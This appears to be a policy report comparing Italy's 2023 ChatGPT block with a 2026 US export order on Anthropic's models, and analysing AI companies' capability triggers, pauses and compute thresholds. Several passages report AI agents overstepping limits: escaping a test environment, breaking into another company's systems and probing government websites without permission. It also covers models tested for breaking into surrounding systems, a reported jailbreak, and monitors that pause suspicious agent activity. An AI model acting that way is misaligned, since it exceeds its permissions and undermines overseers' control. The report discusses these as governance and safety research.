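OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, spoke to the board by video on April 5, and then asked in writing for the order to be lifted. On April 11 the authority set nine conditions, which appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to get the order suspended:

- publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data for training
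- show users that notice when they sign up or return
- let people object to its use of data about them that it got from others, even if they have never used ChatGPT
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction is technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
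- let users object to training on their own data, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask users their age and turn away those who give one under 18

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for proper age checks by May 31.

ChatGPT came back on April 28 under conditions much milder than the accusations. The authority had questioned whether OpenAI could lawfully collect people's data on this scale at all, but it let the service return with notices, opt-outs and an age question that children could answer falsely. None of the nine conditions concerned the security of the data that had leaked. The bargain was reasonable if the authority wanted to get a foreign company to negotiate quickly, but it makes the original emergency look less grave.

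The full investigation ended on November 2, 2024, 19 months after the emergency order, with a fine of €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### What the block cost programmers

The block gave economists an unusual chance to study what happens when a country suddenly loses an AI tool. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each user does and when. They compared the change in Italians' activity after the block with the change in neighbouring countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all of them.

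*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a study of about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that others can install, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of those users made a release on an average day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output showed no clear change, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

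A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before the block and the four after it. Overall, Italians were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day, but their daily chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or other small task) fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

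Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and projects accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have given beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix, or it may have distracted them. But the study used a crude test of experience, counting anyone whose account dated from 2017 or later as less experienced. It also checked many outcomes, which makes flukes more likely. After a correction for this, the rise in accepted changes remained statistically significant, but the rise in the main measure of output could easily have been due to chance.

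The block was also incomplete. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, the number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The study therefore measures the effect of a few days of partial disruption to one tool, which may differ from the effect of a complete block.

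Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block using data on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including the month after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also found that beginners' productivity fell the most, the opposite of the result from the first four days.

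This is the better evidence of the block's effect on work because it covers a longer period, and the four days before Easter are not representative of a month. But a 6.4% effect is still small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between countries. For example, Italy had a public holiday on April 25 and France did not, which alone removes about 5% of a month's working days. If the estimate is right, each developer lost the equivalent of about a day and a quarter of work. Programmers rely on AI far more now, so they would probably lose much more work in a similar block today.

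### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its public version. The restriction applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

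Anthropic shut down both models for everyone that night but kept its other models available. The letter did not restrict American customers, but the company said a full shutdown was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because an online service can't readily tell its users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that AI companies might now need ways to check nationality.

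The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The most detailed public account of what led to it is Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and the order followed within about a day.

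Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and had turned up only a few minor, known flaws that rival models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If Anthropic is right, the order did almost nothing for security. But the company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government has not published its own account, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

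Even if the danger was real, the order was a strange remedy because it used nationality as a proxy for hostile intent, and nationality is a very poor one. The order would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while stopping a Canadian nurse from using Fable for anything.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred only to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk of a technology reaching people who should not have it. No one published a list of what Anthropic had to change, so other developers could not learn from the episode how to avoid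 the same controls.

### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who shows secret chip designs to a foreign colleague in Texas may therefore need a licence.

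It is unclear whether this covers someone who types questions into a chatbot. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis pointing out that the model stays on American servers and the user sees only its answers. The government could reply that a model that can find security flaws is useful to a foreign hacker wherever it runs. That is a good reason to regulate access, but it doesn't necessarily show that Congress did so in 2018.

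An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. Such cases are hard to win because the act exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that government agencies usually face. A challenger generally has to show that the agency lacked the power entirely or violated the Constitution. The government withdrew the controls a week after the suit, which probably left the court with little to decide, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal.

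People also had reason to question the motive for the June order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military could use its models, and one senior official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser does not assume that the order was retaliation, and it may well not have been. But it was bound to look that way, because the government was already fighting with the company and did not explain the order.

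### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked for a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models. Under the framework, developers would give the government confidential access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* welcomed the shorter limit because 90 days is longer than a product cycle, but predicted that participation would be compulsory in practice.

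The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security noted that the president could not have created one without a supporting statute. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. Strictly speaking, it was not, because the disclaimer says only that this part of the order authorizes no licensing, and the Commerce Department relied on a different law. That distinction would have done little to reassure a developer deciding whether to volunteer.

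OpenAI was the first to face that decision. On June 26, with Anthropic's models still offline, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the limited release as "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a general release on July 8.

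The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI limited its release. The government finished it about five weeks later and has kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it, according to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the two sides reached an agreement on documents, but the government still withheld the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

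On October 30 the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited three exemptions in the disclosure law, for classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged communications within the government. "Privileged communication" is an odd description of a document that tells companies how to take part in a programme, though parts of it may well contain sensitive details about testing.

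The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear who has seen the text and whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

The trigger is secret, the government decides, and outsiders don't know what a company must do to get approval. The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, gives an example of how the government could abuse this. It could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a powerful model before an election, and refuse the Democrats the same access. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, though the public might not find out if it did.

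Both the left and the right have criticized the arrangement. When Trump signed the executive order, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued that the order created an involuntary approval system for frontier models. After the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions, it said that events had proved this correct (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

### The two orders side by side

| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
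|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI appeared to be breaking data protection law, and the matter could not wait | Foreign nationals' access to two models threatened national security |
| Measure | A published list of alleged violations | Undisclosed, apparently a report of a jailbreak |
| Decider | The authority's president, then its board nine days later | The commerce secretary |
| Duty | Stop processing Italian users' data | Give no foreign national access without a licence |
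| Company's response | Blocked Italy | Shut both models down worldwide |
| End | Conditions published after 12 days; service back in four weeks | No published conditions; controls withdrawn after 18 days |
| Appeal | An ordinary court, within 60 days for a company based abroad | Very limited review; one known lawsuit and no known ruling |

The US Commerce Department issued its order within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak, while the Garante issued its order ten days after the breach. Anthropic's models were also available again sooner than ChatGPT was. For customers, a short secret order may be less trouble than a longer public one.

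Italy did better on almost everything else. OpenAI knew what the authority accused it of and what would end the block. Its competitors could read the same conditions and fix their own products before they received an order. Anthropic's competitors could learn from the American order only that they should stay on good terms with the government.

The right to appeal did not help much in either country. In Italy, OpenAI had 60 days to go to court, but negotiating was evidently faster, and ChatGPT was back after 28 days. A company that loses customers every day has good reason to accept conditions it might have defeated in court a year later. The issuer of an emergency order therefore has a lot of bargaining power, even when its legal case is weak.

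Both governments also had to use powers meant for something else. Italy used data protection law, which applies when a company processes personal data, and the United States used export law, which applies when technology reaches a foreigner. Neither law let the government target the danger directly, for instance by making Anthropic block one kind of request for a few days while it fixed the safeguards. The European Commission now has a more suitable power, because it can restrict a model under the AI Act itself.

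### How much discretion governments should have

The first argument for broad emergency powers is that ordinary procedures are too slow. The Garante's ordinary investigation of OpenAI took 19 months, and California probably could not change its compute threshold before 2028, while a jailbreak can spread in hours. A company may also discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, when hundreds of millions of people can already use it.

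Legislators also can't list every danger in advance. California listed four kinds of critical incident, but the first serious break-in by AI agents apparently fitted none of them. An official with a general power to act could still have responded. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because publishing the details of a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help people use it.

That last argument justifies less secrecy than the US government has claimed. It doesn't justify giving the company itself no written details or keeping the reasons secret after the controls ended, and it is even less of a reason to withhold the general rules for testing.

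Discretion also leads to mistakes. An official with a day to decide will often rely on whoever called first. Rasser thinks that in the Fable episode, one company's unchecked claims about another company's product determined what the public could use. RANE warns that American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese competitors. How much the restrictions help competitors depends on how long they last, and 18 days is probably too short to make much difference. Customers' doubts about whether an American model will still work next month could last longer.

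The strongest objection to broad discretion is that a government with this power may seldom need to use it, because companies may comply when asked. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government issued no order that a court could review and made no official finding that the model was dangerous. Perhaps OpenAI would have agreed anyway, but each use of an emergency power makes later requests harder to refuse, and requests leave much less of a public record than orders do.

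Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency, as happened with American export controls. After the previous export control act expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a declared emergency every year until Congress passed the 2018 act. Companies knew the rules during those 17 years, but most of them don't know the rules in the framework for frontier models.

Most of the critics accept that governments should have some emergency power. Anthropic's statement supports letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Rasser proposes an AI security agency with its own emergency powers and protections against industry influence. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

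These proposals seem right to keep the power and tighten the procedure. An order could still take effect within the hour. The company should get the evidence the same day, in confidence if necessary, and a list of what it must fix. A judge should see the reasons within a few days, and the order should lapse after 30 days unless the judge extends it. Neither government would have lost much under such a limit, since both services were back within 30 days. Informal requests need a rule too, or officials will prefer them to orders. The simplest rule would make the government publish, within a month, any request to delay or limit a model's release.

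## Capability triggers in AI companies' own safety rules

When the US Commerce Department acted against Fable and Mythos, it had published no test for deciding whether a model was too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI had been writing such tests for their own models since 2023. Under their rules, if tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the gravest dangers, before it continues developing it. SB 53 gives these promises some legal force in California by requiring the companies to publish and follow a safety framework.

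A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, which a compute threshold can only estimate. It applies when a model has a dangerous ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company decides whether its model has that ability, using tests and experts' opinions of the results. If it does, the company must add safeguards, and any hold on the model ends when the company thinks they are good enough. The company therefore decides when a hold starts and ends, even though it loses money during the hold.

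### How the promises changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the next set in place in time. One trigger in the 2025 version was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed ASL-3 safeguards, which combine stronger protection against theft with filters on dangerous requests.

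In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the blanket promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since July 8, starts with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a roadmap for safety work and risk reports with external review. The safety levels are now in an appendix, and another covers commitments related to competitors.

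A risk report can draw on evidence that no single test captures, including a model's behavior in everyday use. But it is much harder to say in advance which finding would make Anthropic stop.

When OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The rating took safeguards into account, so safeguards could bring a riskier model within the limit. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this rule with two thresholds, High and Critical, in an updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was still using in September 2026. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

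A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. In Kaplow's terms this threshold is a standard, because someone has to judge how many systems are "many" and which targets count as hardened.

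Experts disagreed about the 2025 changes. Fortune reports that some praised the clearer risk categories. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the structure more sensible but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

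Both companies have a reasonable argument for taking competitors into account. If one stops alone, it loses customers, and another company's model may create the same danger anyway. But a rule with this exception gives the public the least protection when a careless competitor is ahead, which is when they need it most.

OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of those practices, including the ones that go beyond what the laws require.

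### What caused each pause

Written conditions have led to some of the companies' best-known safety decisions, but incidents and managers' judgement have caused at least as many.

| Date | Decision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Written condition |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Managers' judgement |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stricter security | Written condition |
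| August 2026 | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in some training | Incident, with a possible written trigger |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | Incident |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers' judgement of test results |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Managers' judgement |

Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it applied them as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

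In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability and gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software. The formal thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy had covered weapons and automated AI research, while hacking was only under study, so the restriction seems to have come from managers' judgement. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

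OpenAI made its clearest use of a written trigger on August 7, 2026, when it announced it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to the framework.

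Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in at Hugging Face and the possible Critical rating. The break-in was probably the main cause of the two-week pause, because OpenAI later said that the pause followed it and that Astra had played no part in it.

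The break-in also exposes a gap in the framework. OpenAI reserves its strictest development requirements for models rated Critical, and in July it had not rated any model Critical, yet its agents got into another company's systems during a test. The trigger was set too high for that danger, or it was based on the wrong measure, since a model with moderate hacking ability that tends to ignore limits can do more harm than a more capable model that stays within them. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

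The large training run restarted on August 28, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and gave only a small group access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which agents went beyond their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without permission. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had met that condition, and training resumed on October 1.

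OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Tests informed the decision, but OpenAI does not seem to have published the score the model needed to pass. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

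Judgement helped here because a list of dangerous abilities drafted in 2023 would probably not have included "too persistent". A company that acted only on written triggers might have released the model. But a different manager, or the same one in a worse financial quarter, could have decided that the model was fit for release.

### A trigger that works in minutes

OpenAI has also built a much faster conditional rule into its training systems. Detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively dismiss the concern within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring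 adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors.

This is the closest thing in either company's rules to a stock market circuit breaker, because doubt leads to a halt. But an agent that works much faster than a person can run for up to an hour before anybody stops it, whereas exchanges can halt trading within a second. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so most of the remaining delay probably comes from people deciding whether to give the order.

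### Tests that stop measuring anything

A capability trigger relies on a test of that capability, and tests quickly stop being useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score means the test is saturated and can't show how much harder a task the model could have managed. OpenAI was also worried that Astra's training data included information about these flaws. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

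Twenty items give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model gets one try at each and solves 15, it scores 75%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit this result, runs from 51% to 91%. If the company had set its trigger at 70%, the test could not show whether the model had reached it. OpenAI also relied on experts, who saw Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. This evidence is more convincing than a benchmark score, but gathering it requires scarce specialists and is hard for others to repeat.

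METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a wider version of the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks.

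If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. A company that wrote a test with tasks ten times too long for today's models would therefore need a new test in about a year. Each of those tasks would take a skilled person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and someone would have to pay several people to complete it to measure its difficulty.

When test results were uncertain, both companies acted if they could not rule the danger out. This is sensible because it stops a company from treating an inconclusive test as permission to continue. It makes the trigger somewhat too broad, but that does little harm if the safeguards are ready. Astra's case suggests that the error is often small anyway, since OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm Critical rating in less than four weeks.

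No rule as strict applies to the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a much weaker standard than ruling out failure. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI has other safeguards, including misuse-detection software and reviews of suspicious accounts, so the real risk should be lower. But outsiders cannot tell how much lower, or what figure would have been too high for release.

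Good results also may not last from one version to the next. OpenAI tested whether its models would break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but less than four weeks later it shelved the next version over unauthorized behavior.

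Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested simpler limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross these limits until they reached a concrete safety milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think perplexity would be harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe, though manipulation would still be possible. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that predicted ordinary text badly because it never used the letter Z.

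### Who checks the company's answer

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank, objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and also assesses whether a model meets it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how the rating compares with another company's. The institute still credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against the company's own interest. OpenAI had also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. Those tests can improve the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision.

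The best available check on a company's judgement is METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models, but mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

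METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a serious problem for an if-then rule. If a model is safe mostly because it is weak, the safeguards have to be ready before it becomes strong, and METR's own figures suggest that capabilities are rising very fast. A correct finding that the risk was low in July could still be a poor guide to the risk in December.

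METR's review doesn't show that Anthropic hid a dangerous model, and few companies would give a critic access to this kind of material. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators should be able to see whether staff follow the rules day to day, which a reviewer can't tell from a finished report. They would be even more useful if they could publish without the company's permission and had some power to stop a release.

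### Six weeks, 14 days and two to three days

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had", as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment.

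Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Neither pause depends on a published test result. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed, but Amodei does not say in his paragraph on the delay what would show that more time was needed. When training starts in January, outsiders will know that six weeks have passed but will have to take the company's word that the standard has been met.

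Anthropic's other new measure is a true conditional rule. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement. The window ends automatically, which few of the other safety measures do. Anthropic still has to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training is finished. The end of training is hard to determine because companies often keep training a model after they start using it.

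The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled both measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he says this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can keep using existing models to improve their methods, then start the January run with the improved methods.

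The 14-day wait does more, because it recurs with every new model.

| Measure, if companies keep to it throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei would like legislators to require the longer wait of every frontier company. The AI Futures Project calls these estimates highly uncertain. It also generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

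A second calculation, in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Because they used the AI Futures Project's model, their agreement with the first calculation adds little independent support. Amodei had written in September that pacing might give "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

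Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost indescribably inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would come after self-improvement takes off. Even if each 14-day wait stopped research completely, the total delay would be 84 days.

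Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, and argues that stopping is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

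Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. A six-week delay can be a large sacrifice for Anthropic and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could also be worthwhile without postponing those capabilities at all, if it stops thieves from stealing the model or if better training prevents a serious incident. The estimate of two to three days is a good reason to doubt that the delay will give society time to prepare, but it is little help in judging whether Anthropic's security will be better in January.

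One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done without a pause. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with the one Anthropic followed.

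Amodei also wants governments to enforce the if-then rule. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the proposal to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security." Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, partly because blocking models would require officials to make contested judgements about each model's risk. But Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

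## Proposals to replace or repair the compute threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies also have their own capability triggers, but they judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Researchers and legislators have proposed four other triggers. One compares a model's training compute with the largest training run so far. The others depend on how much the developer spends, how well the model does in tests, or whether the system has certain forbidden traits.

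### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many more, and compares the result with a threshold that moves. Under the moving threshold, a regulator would find the size of the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, say, apply the rules to every new model that took at least a tenth as much computation. If the largest run had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25.

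Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with the total computing power used for AI. They averaged two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times as much weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They assumed developers would use 40% of this computing power to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in 2027 and 2028.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. The largest model's share is harder to predict, since it has ranged from 10% to 46% in recent years, so the researchers drew it at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

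| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A regulator would need more staff every year under a fixed threshold, but could plan for about 14 to 16 new models a year under the moving threshold.

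That stability follows largely from the simulation's assumptions, because the number of models near the top depends on how concentrated the market is. If the largest model uses 16% of the year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90% and average 39% of its compute, there will be about 14 of them (0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39)), however much compute there is in total. The historical counts partly support this result. From 2020 to 2023 they were 7, 19, 16 and 11, with no clear trend, although training runs grew enormously.

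The 90% intervals contained every actual count that Kumar and Manning checked for 2020 to 2023. This test was fairly easy to pass because the intervals are wide and the researchers built the model with data from the same years. The database leaves out less notable models, which makes the forecasts too low. Overestimates of training compute, like those for Claude, would make them too high.

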